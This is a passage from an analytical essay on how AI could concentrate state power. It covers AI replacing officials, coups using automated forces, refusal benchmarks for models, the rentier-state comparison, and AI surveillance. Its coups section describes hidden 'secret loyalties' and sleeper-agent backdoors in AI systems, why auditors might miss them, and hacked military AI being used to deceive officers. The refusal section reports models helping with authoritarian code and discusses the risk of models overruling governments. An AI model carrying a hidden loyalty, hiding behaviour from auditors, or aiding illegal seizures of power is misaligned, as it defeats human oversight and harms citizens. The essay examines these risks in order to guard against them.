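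Rozenshtein's main evidence comes from 2025. That January, the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation, and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used Llama 2, a model from Meta, to sort the replies. In a later email, DOGE asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and it used AI to assess whether their work was "mission critical". He argues that a model that can do this can also look for dissent or disloyalty. Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama 2, because the model is openly available, whereas a company that sells access to its models can withdraw that access.

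This shows that officials were willing to use AI to judge employees at scale, but not that they screened anyone for loyalty or that the model's judgements were any good. An imitation president would also concentrate less power in the president than the idea suggests. A president's speeches offer little guidance on most wetlands permits, so the model would have to guess. The staff who chose its training data and decided which guesses to show the president would gain power of their own.

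AI is already reducing the number of people needed for some government tasks. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, which lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. At the 2% refusal rate used above, the chance that at least one person objects to an illegal use of the system falls from almost 100% to about 33%. The other 1,980 analysts would have mattered even if they were loyal, because they would have known what was going on.

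Defenders of presidential control make the serious point that unelected officials should not be able to bury an elected president's directives. The Daily Economy's opinion piece *Partisans Miss the Point by Debating the Unitary Executive* gives the conservative version of this argument, that the alternative to presidential control is "rule by bureaucrats". The refusal formula supports this complaint because it also applies to lawful orders. If each of 200 officials is 2% likely to leak or sabotage a legitimate policy they dislike, at least one of them almost certainly will.

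Rozenshtein argues that if democratic legitimacy requires the president to control every executive decision, then a model that applied the president's preferences everywhere would make the government as accountable as possible. He considers that conclusion absurd, and suggests that bureaucratic slack, professional independence and expert dissent may be what protects the country from tyranny.

He is right that a president who can get anything done instantly is dangerous, but he does not distinguish officials who refuse to break the law from those who obstruct lawful policy. Only the refusal is clearly defensible in a democracy. With human officials, it is hard to keep the refusal and get rid of the obstruction, because both depend on the same job security and discretion. AI might make it possible to separate them, if designers could build systems that carry out lawful orders promptly and refuse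 illegal ones. The Daily Economy prefers an older remedy, in which Congress takes back decisions it has left to presidents and agencies.

### Coups using automated forces

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with automated military forces. A leader could give an illegal order to systems designed to obey him. Someone could also activate a secret loyalty in the systems, hack systems that were otherwise sound, or quietly build a new force with automated factories.

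None of these requires control of the whole army. Davidson suggests that 10% of military systems might be enough if they were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers, because standing aside when the law is unclear looks like the cautious choice, but the minority would win if most of the army did so. Singh describes a similar outcome when soldiers see nobody resisting a coup and stay in their barracks.

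A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one party while appearing to serve its institution. Forethought, which compares such a system to a human spy, thinks executives at AI companies are the most likely source, though a government official or a foreign state could also be responsible. The loyalty could spread if a company used the compromised system to help build its successors, and it might reach a ministry or an army years later without any official knowing.

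Singular loyalty is visible, so a court or legislature can object before anyone deploys the system, but they can't object to a secret loyalty they don't know about. A secret loyalty also threatens the head of government, because the system may be loyal to someone else. Even an ambitious president therefore has a selfish reason to want independent audits.

Researchers have built "sleeper agents", test models that hide a behaviour until a particular condition appears. But in 2025 Forethought still considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. It expected that to change as AI took over AI development, because fewer people would be watching. Detection methods would also improve, but auditors might still fall behind if the developer had much better AI than they did or withheld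 the training data.

Hacking is another way copies could fail together. If one developer's AI designed most of an army's systems in a hurry, many of them would probably share software, and a few flaws could leave most of them open to attack. An attacker would not have to take over every system. Forethought imagines a president who disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

In another of its scenarios, which involves no robots, officers have come to rely on one AI system for strategic advice because it is better than the alternatives. A few senior officials hack the system and use it to tell every officer at the same time that the coup has broad support and is already over. The message serves the same purpose as a broadcast from a captured radio station, except that each officer receives it privately from a system they trust. This scenario requires much less progress in AI than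 replacing infantry would.

Full replacement may be a long way off, because even after someone had built robots as capable as soldiers, an army would have to buy them in large numbers. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that gunpowder helped democracy because rulers needed masses of ordinary men to fight, and that robot soldiers could undo this long trend. It adds that robots may carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. One reader objects that infantry weapons were already defeating mounted knights by about 1500, without producing democracy.

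Another reader argues that robots are no better than human soldiers at persuading people to accept a government. A hostile population can sabotage mines, factories and roads, so a ruler needs some legitimacy to get anything from the territory, unless he is willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. The disagreement is over that exception, because human soldiers often refuse to massacre their fellow citizens, and a ruler with obedient machines would not need soldiers' consent.

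Seizing power therefore takes less automation than holding it. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a small automated force might be enough to take a capital. Governing a hostile country afterwards would take far more automation, and the objection about legitimacy is strongest at that stage.

### Whether current models refuse

In March 2026, Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on authoritarian methods from history, such as building a surveillance system to repress dissidents. Hall made the requests at six levels of difficulty, from asking directly to hiding the request in a programming task. When he asked directly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most of the time. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half of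 the direct requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

The differences between the models almost disappeared when Hall asked for small changes to software. All five complied nearly every time, even though the surrounding code had an obvious authoritarian purpose. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to people it identified as critics of a company. In a similar case, Claude made the change but flagged a concern.

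These coding results are more relevant to automated government than the direct refusals, because a ministry would ask an AI system to repair a database or sort files faster, and would rarely ask it to build a dictatorship. Human clerks have often worked in the same way, on one part of a project without seeing the whole. Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked the scores against human judgement, but the contrast is too large for modest scoring errors to explain.

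According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and the company's own results show that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than earlier versions. Training on a public test can raise a model's score more than it improves the model's behaviour, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers have not seen. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts his test into 96 requests, twelve of them about military coups, and includes paraphrases to check whether models still refuse when the wording changes.

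A larger study, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026), tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on requests in which the user wanted to gain power, take it from somebody, or both. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to take power from someone without gaining any, and 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from someone else. Among requests of this last kind, they refused 13.8% when one individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would.

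The models treated threats to a whole society as more serious, but they still gave at least some help with more than half of the requests that posed one. That is less alarming than it sounds, because Martorell and colleagues deliberately left out illegal or harmful methods, and a request to gain influence over a society may be ordinary politics. They also recorded only the first answer to each request and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching it on lowered refusal rates. The study therefore measures how cautious models are about power in general and is weak evidence of how they would treat an unlawful order.

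Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across the 24 models, so a government that wanted a compliant workforce could choose models that rarely refuse. Yet all 24 refused power grabs more often than requests merely to weaken someone, which suggests that models from different companies share some tendencies. A government that used models from five companies may therefore get fewer than five independent judgements about whether to refuse an order.

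Martorell and colleagues also found that models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. In an automated ministry, where many instructions would come from other AI systems, this tendency could be a small check, though an agent could get around it by claiming to be a person.

Partial compliance is harder to interpret. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on requests drawn from authoritarian states' real campaigns to influence opinion in other countries. Most models helped at least some of the time. When they complied, some toned down the claims, much as a reluctant official might soften a minister's statement, while others invented details that made the result more harmful than the original.

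A model's refusals can also protect a ruler. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that ten commercial models refused 34% of requests to write material criticising governments and leaders in countries with restrictive governments, but only 14% in countries with permissive ones. If models used inside a state behaved this way, a legislator's staff or an auditor might get less help where criticism was most needed. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how well a model limits power unless we also know whose requests it refuses.

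All these tests use models that developers offer to customers. Hall warns in *Free Systems* that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. Some company employees already use versions with few safeguards, and a government might obtain one too. Good results on a public model are therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist the people with the most power to misuse it.

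People also disagree about whether models should refuse officials at all. Hall gives arguments for both sides. Without good values, increasingly powerful models become tools for anyone who wants to abuse them. But a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be routine administration or part of a censorship programme, and the model often cannot tell which. If it refuses anyway, a private company is in effect overruling an elected government. Hall wants models to be better at recognising what they are building, but would let laws, regulators and contracts determine when they should act on that knowledge.

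AI could still obey the law more reliably than people do. During a coup, soldiers fear ending up on the losing side and officials fear losing their pensions. A well-designed AI system would not have these fears, so it could keep refusing illegal orders even after a radio announcement had persuaded the people around it to give in. But it would have to recognize correctly which orders were illegal, even when a leader had used AI to write a convincing legal justification. Having it ask the courts would not fully solve this problem, because courts can abuse their position too. Forethought points out that if a supreme court suddenly claimed executive and legislative power, soldiers would probably ignore it, whereas AI systems trained to defer completely to judges would help it take over.

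## Automated production and a government's need for its citizens

A leader who replaced officials and soldiers with machines would still need money to run them. Most governments raise much of their money by taxing people's wages and what they buy with them, so a leader who ruins or drives out the workforce loses revenue. If AI and robots did the work, he would lose less revenue by mistreating people.

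*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that states serve citizens partly because they need them. States have relied on people's labour to run the economy and the administration, on their taxes, and on their military service. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers therefore had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Autocrats had the same reason, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations.

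### Mines, factories and power stations without workers

A general strike is the most direct way for people to use this dependence against a ruler. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, a general strike stopped much of the city's power and transport, and many officials refused to work for the new government. The putsch collapsed within days. If machines had run the power stations and trains, the strike would not have stopped them. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage for this reason. They add that harmful industries, which now struggle to recruit, could easily hire competent AI workers.

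If a handful of companies owned the systems that did most of the work, the government would also depend on them for revenue instead of on millions of taxpayers. The owners might gain much of the bargaining power that citizens lost. In selectorate theory's terms, they would join the winning coalition, and a president who depended on five companies for most of his budget would have to keep all five satisfied.

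Automated factories could also make it easier to build weapons in secret, which is one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes. As with illegal orders, a leak is less likely when fewer people are involved. If each worker independently had a 0.5% chance of telling a journalist or a legislator what the plant makes, the chance of a leak would be about 99% with 1,000 workers and about 5% with ten.

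Those figures exaggerate the difference, because many workers do not know what they are making. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom had no idea they were helping to build a bomb, and officials hid the project from most of Congress. The secrets that reached the Soviet Union came from people who understood the work, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Automation would therefore help a government conceal a project most if AI took over the design and testing, since human designers have to know what they are making.

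A secret factory still leaves physical traces. It uses electricity, takes in metal, chips and explosives, and ships finished goods, and satellites can photograph the site. Legislators who feared a hidden force could audit these supplies without waiting for an informer. Some weapons would be harder to detect. A plant that makes delivery drones buys many of the same parts as one that makes armed drones, so electricity bills and shipping records would reveal little about which kind a plant makes.

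### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people influence a state. People influence it explicitly when they say what they want through voting and public consultation, and implicitly because the state relies on them to do its work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence may matter more, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

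Their chapter on the state examines this dependence in taxation, the security forces and the law. If AI produced most of the economy's output, the state would have less reason to develop its citizens' skills. If machines replaced police and soldiers, the state would no longer rely on people who can refuse orders, and revolution would become a weaker threat. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, they could become so complicated that people would need another AI to understand them.

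Citizens could lose their influence over government without anyone planning it. Governments adopt AI to keep up with rivals and save money, and because an AI system they control does not build its own power base, as an ambitious minister might. For a time the results may look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to work out what to legislate and even what the law is, and voters can change very little. In the worst case, the state comes to treat its population as a threat or a nuisance.

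Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians as well as voters to lose influence over decisions, so a president who replaced an obstructive bureaucracy with AI systems might be unable to understand or direct them. That gives leaders a selfish reason to be careful, though one who expects to leave office in four years may not care.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption. But slow change gives people time to interrupt it. For example, workers who still run the power stations could strike over the government's plans to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will coordinate in time, because companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

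*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a narrower argument about money. Drago and Laine think states and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten those institutions' hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that could do almost any job would remove the first reason. They compare such AI to oil because it needs enormous investment, a few organisations control it, and it can make them money without most people's help.

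Drago and Laine use schools to answer the common objection that people will always want humans to do certain jobs. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but their preference gives a government no financial reason to pay for one if education no longer raises tax revenue. Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the problems that come with oil. Oil runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, and someone has to pump it. AI would keep improving and could eventually replace even the workers who pump the oil.

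Drago and Laine also suggest a way to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share of governments' revenue from AI companies approached those oil shares, they would depend on AI much as these two depend on oil. But Norway and Saudi Arabia treat their people very differently, so we can't predict how a state will treat people from its source of income alone.

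*The Intelligence Curse* proposes three remedies: safety technology that does not require central control, AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and institutions closer to ordinary people. AI that helps workers addresses the problem most directly, because it would keep people's work valuable. But it would be hard to sustain if a company could make more money by replacing its staff.

### What repression would cost

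Automation could weaken a ruler's financial incentive to avoid repression. Suppose a crackdown cuts what people produce by 30%, because some emigrate, some go to prison and others stop taking risks. If human work supplies 80% of government revenue, revenue falls by 0.3 × 80%, or 24%. Few governments could absorb that without cutting something important, possibly police pay. If human work supplies only 10%, revenue falls by 3%, which most governments could cover by borrowing.

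The 30% figure is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that tax rates stay the same, that revenue is proportional to output, and that the crackdown does not affect the machines. Revenue from "human work" includes the taxes people pay when they spend their wages.

A government can come to depend less on its citizens even if they remain as productive as before. Suppose human work brings in 80 of a government's 100 units of revenue, and automated production then raises the total to 800 while the human part stays at 80. A crackdown that loses the government 24 units would have left it with 76 before automation, but now leaves it with 776. A government at war or deeply in debt might still need the 24 units.

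The calculation also leaves out what the government spends on people. If the government collected 80 units from its citizens and spent 200 on their schools, hospitals and pensions, driving some of them abroad could improve its budget. The incentive would then be worse than the 3% figure implies. But repression costs money, and a ruler may have reasons other than revenue to avoid it.

### The evidence from oil

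Rentier states are the closest real test of these arguments. In theory, taxpayers demand a say in how the government spends their money, whereas a government with oil revenue can keep taxes low and buy off its opponents.

Two field experiments support the idea that taxation leads people to engage with their government and monitor it. *The participation dividend of taxation* examines a campaign that collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, out of 356 in a large Congolese city. Compliance was 11.6% in the taxed neighbourhoods and 0.1% in the others. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend town hall meetings or submit evaluations of the government, a relative increase of 31%. Most owners in these neighbourhoods did not pay, so being asked for money may have been enough to make some people take part. *What Have We Learned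 about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) describes an experiment in Blora, Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. Both experiments concern local government, and neither shows that taxed citizens can restrain a president.

Ross, a political scientist who has studied oil and democracy since 2001, concludes from comparisons between countries that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer. He found that no country with a high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. He also cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil reduced democracy. But many such studies rely on similar national data, and Ross thinks researchers may have kept analyzing those data after it stopped being useful.

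Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states might be autocratic for older reasons that have nothing to do with oil, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no resource curse in statistical models of up to 163 countries.

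Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They argue that comparing oil states only with their own past leaves out a control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil became democratic much faster. They also argue that oil could not have had its full effect until governments nationalised the industry, because foreign companies had taken most of the profit. By one estimate they cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

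Countries' annual chances of becoming democratic fit this explanation. Andersen and Ross count a country as an oil producer if it produces more than $100 worth of oil per person a year.

| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil has about a 31% chance of becoming democratic within ten years, and a country with oil has about a 15% chance. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500 per person, the annual rates after 1980 were 3.51% for countries below it and 0.74% for countries above it.

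These are raw comparisons between countries, so Andersen and Ross also ran models that account for fixed differences between them. In these models, oil still held back democracy after about 1980, but the size of the effect depends heavily on when the later period begins. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if that period begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. A sceptic could object that they found the break between periods in the same data they used to test it, though the nationalisations give an independent reason to expect one. Even on their estimates, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984.

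Evidence from countries that are running out of oil supports the same conclusion. Researchers studied 36 producers whose output had fallen for at least ten years and found that 33 were more democratic a decade after production peaked. They had also democratized more than the general trend, so the worldwide spread of democracy cannot explain all of the change.

Scholars still dispute the resource curse, and Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that they do not even define it consistently. PoliSciData summarises a paper that uses the history of the Arabian Peninsula to attribute oil's apparent effect on autocrats' survival to survivorship bias. If oil helped small monarchies stay independent while larger neighbours absorbed those without it, today's list of countries would contain too many oil-rich autocracies. The paper claims that correcting for this bias removes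 the effect. If other researchers confirmed that, it would be a serious problem for the theory.

Oil's effect on existing democracies looks much weaker. *The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, the best-known case, had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service, working courts and an active press when it discovered oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that politics in Guyana, where the oil boom is much more recent, has not changed in the way the resource curse theory predicts.

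This is only somewhat reassuring for democracies that adopt AI. An oil-rich government still needs human officials and soldiers, and its citizens can still strike in most other industries. AI could free a government from depending on both its citizens' work and their taxes, and no oil state has ever been in that position.

Andersen and Ross's explanation also implies that it matters who receives the income. When foreign companies kept the oil profits, oil did little to help autocrats. A president who nationalised the leading AI companies would therefore come closer to running a rentier state than a president who taxed many competing companies at rates set by the legislature.

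Oil and AI also differ in who buys the product. In a classic rentier state, foreigners buy the oil, so the government can prosper while its own people are poor. AI companies that mainly serve their home market need customers with money, which gives them and the government a reason to keep incomes up. Drago and Laine reply that companies could increasingly sell to one another, and that much of the economy could run without ordinary consumers. The strength of the analogy depends largely on whether they are right.

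### Who could still stop the machines

Machines are still far from running a whole supply chain. Driverless trucks haul ore in some large mines, but people still service the trucks, repair power lines and fix the many unexpected breakdowns. Drago and Laine accept that there may be a period when AI does most desk work and people still earn money from manual work. Electricians and mechanics might then have more power over a government than lawyers or programmers.

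A few such workers could restore much of the dependence that automation removes. In the earlier calculation, human work supplied 10% of revenue and a crackdown did not affect automated production. If the crackdown instead provokes a strike by maintenance workers that cuts automated output by 20%, the government loses 21% of its revenue, nearly as much as when people did most of the work. Human work accounts for 3 percentage points of that loss and automated production for 18.

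However, a small group is easier to replace or pay off. In 1981, US President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept a reduced service running with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike. Maintenance workers would have more bargaining power if their skills were scarce and breakdowns were frequent, but less if robots could do even part of their job for a few months while the government trained replacements.

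Energy suppliers could stop an automated economy fastest, since a data centre without outside power shuts down once its batteries and generators run out. But power stations are inside the country, where the executive can send in police or install new managers. The executive would still need people who can run the grid, unless AI already ran it. A government has less control over a foreign gas supplier, but it can store fuel or switch to another source.

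Companies that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines could also constrain a government, but more slowly. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. If they refused to supply a government, its existing data centres and robots would keep working, but it would have trouble expanding them and eventually replacing worn-out parts. A ruler who only needed to get through one crisis could ignore those problems.

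The executive also controls some of these supplies. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how the Trump administration reversed its controls on semiconductor exports, despite protests from security experts and former officials of Trump's first administration. The US government can therefore use chips to pressure other countries, but this power does not restrain the president, because he controls it and can change his mind about how to use it.

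An executive has less power to command foreign states than any other supplier of AI, though it can bargain with them or threaten them. But foreign states have no duty to protect another country's citizens. A leader who rented AI from abroad would depend on the foreign government that could cut it off, and would be answerable to that government instead of to the people he governed. That government might prefer a compliant autocrat to an unpredictable democracy.

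### Ownership, votes and abundance

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people who lost their wages could still benefit from growth by owning shares, or through redistribution or a universal basic income. If pension funds and individuals owned most of the AI companies, dividends could replace wages, and governments would again tax their citizens' income.

Owning shares would give people less leverage than working does. Workers can disrupt a power station by refusing to run it, but the station keeps running when a shareholder sells. Shareholders also depend on courts to stop the government from seizing their property. Wide ownership would make seizure politically harder, because millions of owners would object, but it would spread income more reliably than political power.

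The right to vote does not depend on earning wages either. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote. This is a strong objection to the idea that governments look after only those who are economically useful. The finding by Wiens and colleagues that resource income does not bring down democracies supports this objection.

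But votes restrain a leader only if officials count them honestly and soldiers refuse to overturn the result. Retired people can rely on others to do this. If AI had replaced those officials and soldiers, the vote would be only as secure as the AI's instructions. Norway built its institutions before the oil money arrived, and the equivalent for AI would be to settle those instructions while the government still needed people's consent.

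Abundance could also make it cheaper for a government to support its citizens. If automation made an economy ten times larger, a government could give everyone today's average income for a tenth of its output. Even a fairly selfish ruler might spend that much to avoid unrest. Drago and Laine object that a state which taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind competitors that did not. That would be a serious concern if the tax took half of output, but much less so if it took a tenth.

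Some governments with oil money have looked after their citizens, while others have neglected them. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat whom citizens could not vote out ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would remain credible against a government with advanced surveillance and armed drones.

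## Cheaper surveillance and selective enforcement

Police never learn of most minor offences, such as driving a little over the speed limit, subletting a room without permission, or forgetting to declare a cash payment. Laws against these things are tolerable partly because enforcing them against everyone would cost too much.

Suppose a city has a million adults, and each breaks some minor rule 20 times a year. If an officer needs two hours to detect and process each offence, handling all 20 million would take 40 million hours. A force of 2,000 officers who each work 1,600 hours a year has 3.2 million hours, so it could handle only 8% of the offences even if it did nothing else. If software found the offences and prepared the cases, and an officer spent one minute approving each, handling them all would take about 333,000 hours, roughly a tenth of the force's time.

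The high cost of surveillance also protects people who have broken no law. In a 2012 US Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a car by GPS for four weeks, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, not constitutional or statutory. Following someone for weeks took so many officers that police rarely did it.

### From a database to an arrest

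A government that wants to act against protesters has to identify them, decide which of them matter and then reach them. AI lowers the cost of some of these steps much more than others.

Officials can start by combining records that different agencies collected for different reasons. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, describe the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in China's Xinjiang region use to monitor the Uyghur minority. It combines biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data, as well as records of second-hand cars. Police can learn very little from an electricity bill alone, but by combining it with a phone's location they can find out that somebody has a guest.

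Facial recognition can identify people in a crowd, and number plate readers can link cars to their owners. Officers once had to do this by watching video, so this is probably where AI saves the most labour.

Next, a model or a set of rules ranks the people identified. Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used to recommend targets in Gaza, was more likely to label people as militants if they often changed phones or addresses, which is common in wartime. The IJOP uses advanced image recognition to collect data, but investigators found that simple rules determined whom police detained.

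Someone still has to choose the targets, either by setting the score at which officials act or by deciding whose cases they open first. An official who first opens the cases of people who attended a protest is making a political choice, even if it looks like a technical setting.

Acting on the list remains the hardest step to automate, because an arrest takes officers. But officers can use surveillance to work out where to wait. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a way for metro passengers to pay their fares. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Former protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before anyone had planned a demonstration. A government can impose some penalties without officers, by automatically sending a fine or refusing a permit.

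### Punishing opponents under existing laws

All police forces enforce laws selectively because they lack the time to pursue every violation. Selective enforcement becomes a political weapon when officials choose whom to punish based on loyalty.

Suppose 60% of shopkeepers break some fire or signage rule, and inspectors have time to prosecute 2% of all shopkeepers each year. If inspectors choose offenders at random, each offender has about a 3% chance of being prosecuted. Now suppose that 3% of shopkeepers donate to the opposition and break the rules as often as everyone else. Software finds violations in street photographs, and officials match them to donation records. Donors who broke a rule are only 1.8% of shopkeepers, so inspectors could prosecute all of them without hiring anyone or inventing charges.

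In 1940 Robert Jackson, then US attorney general, warned federal prosecutors against picking a person first and looking for an offence afterwards. He said the law books contained so many crimes that a prosecutor could find a technical violation by almost anyone. That search took an investigator's time in 1940, and AI could save most of it. If a government used AI this way, the number of prosecutions would not rise, so the annual statistics would look normal. Every defendant would be guilty, and a judge who heard one case would see nothing wrong with it. The legislature would have no new law to vote on.

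Cheap enforcement could also make the law fairer. Speed cameras catch a minister's friends as well as his critics, and both are fined unless someone cancels the tickets. But a government that fined everyone who broke a rule would soon face demands to repeal it. If it fines only its opponents, most voters are unaffected and have little reason to object.

Defendants can claim selective prosecution, but it is hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who alleged racial bias could not obtain the relevant government files until they had some evidence that prosecutors had not prosecuted similar people of other races. That evidence is hard to find because court records do not include people who were never prosecuted. An automated system's logs would include them, so a law requiring officials to keep those logs and show them to judges could make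 selective enforcement easier to prove.

### Six systems under different governments

Sania and colleagues asked which design and operating choices help AI systems serve authoritarian ends, and whether those choices differ between democracies and autocracies. They expected large differences. They chose systems that were used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, that had enough public documentation in English, and for which there was credible evidence of machine learning or other advanced statistics. They also wanted a range of political regimes, which they judged using ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House, two organisations that assess democracy around the world.

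Besides the IJOP, Sfera and Lavender, the researchers studied Flock Safety's number plate cameras in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, and SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud. They traced each system through ten stages: ideation, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. They then looked for features that supported any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule.

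| Characteristic | Meaning | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive's hold over force and other compulsion | Flock Safety's cameras, in more than 6,000 US cities, connect to national police databases |
| Accountability erosion | Removal or weakening of oversight | Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence work |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks that exist but that nobody really enforces | US officers must log a reason for each plate search, but often give vague ones |
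| Information control | Monopolising or manipulating information, including through invasive monitoring | Xinjiang officials pool personal data from public and private life |
| Anticipatory repression | Coercion before anyone has acted | Moscow police arrest past protesters ahead of holidays |
| Boundary control | Categories that exclude or disadvantage some groups | In tests, SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged more applicants who were not Dutch |

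The features did not clearly separate democracies from autocracies. Police in Britain, Russia, China and the United States all use systems that combine data from many sources. Safeguards in both Lavender and Flock Safety's network were undermined because users did not reliably follow them. The Israeli military said analysts checked each target against legal criteria, but investigative reporters found that some spent only 20 seconds confirming that the target was male, although Lavender misidentified about 10% of people.

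Moscow's surveillance system is centralised, and few bodies can veto what its operators do. Flock Safety's cameras belong to thousands of separate customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations, so no single body is clearly responsible for misuse. Informal sharing between those customers and the police also lets federal agents get around state limits on licence-plate data. Dividing a system among many owners is therefore a poor safeguard if they all share what they collect.

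The study is better at showing how such systems work than how much harm they do. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them for later research. The same feature can have very different consequences in Amsterdam and Xinjiang. Officials in Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck after bias audits, whereas Chinese police have continued to expand the IJOP. Because the study covers only six well-known systems, it also cannot show how common these features are.

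### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Police buy more surveillance technology where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to measure whether surveillance reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) worked around this problem using Chinese data. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial recognition, drawn from a database of nearly three million government purchases. They then compared prefectures, a level of local government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

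Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 incidents, the number of contracts rose by about 0.7 the next quarter, an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations. Prefectures averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases of high-resolution cameras also rose, by more than 0.4 standard deviations.

Rapid local growth or some other factor might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but presumably doesn't otherwise affect what police buy. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether an area would have unrest too. When they used only the unrest predicted by the weather, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

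Beraja and colleagues used the same idea to test whether the technology worked. Among prefectures with equally favourable weather for protest, those that had bought more facial recognition saw less unrest. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, they put the reduction at half, though the coefficients in their table imply about 60%. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because well-run or technologically advanced prefectures have fewer protests anyway.

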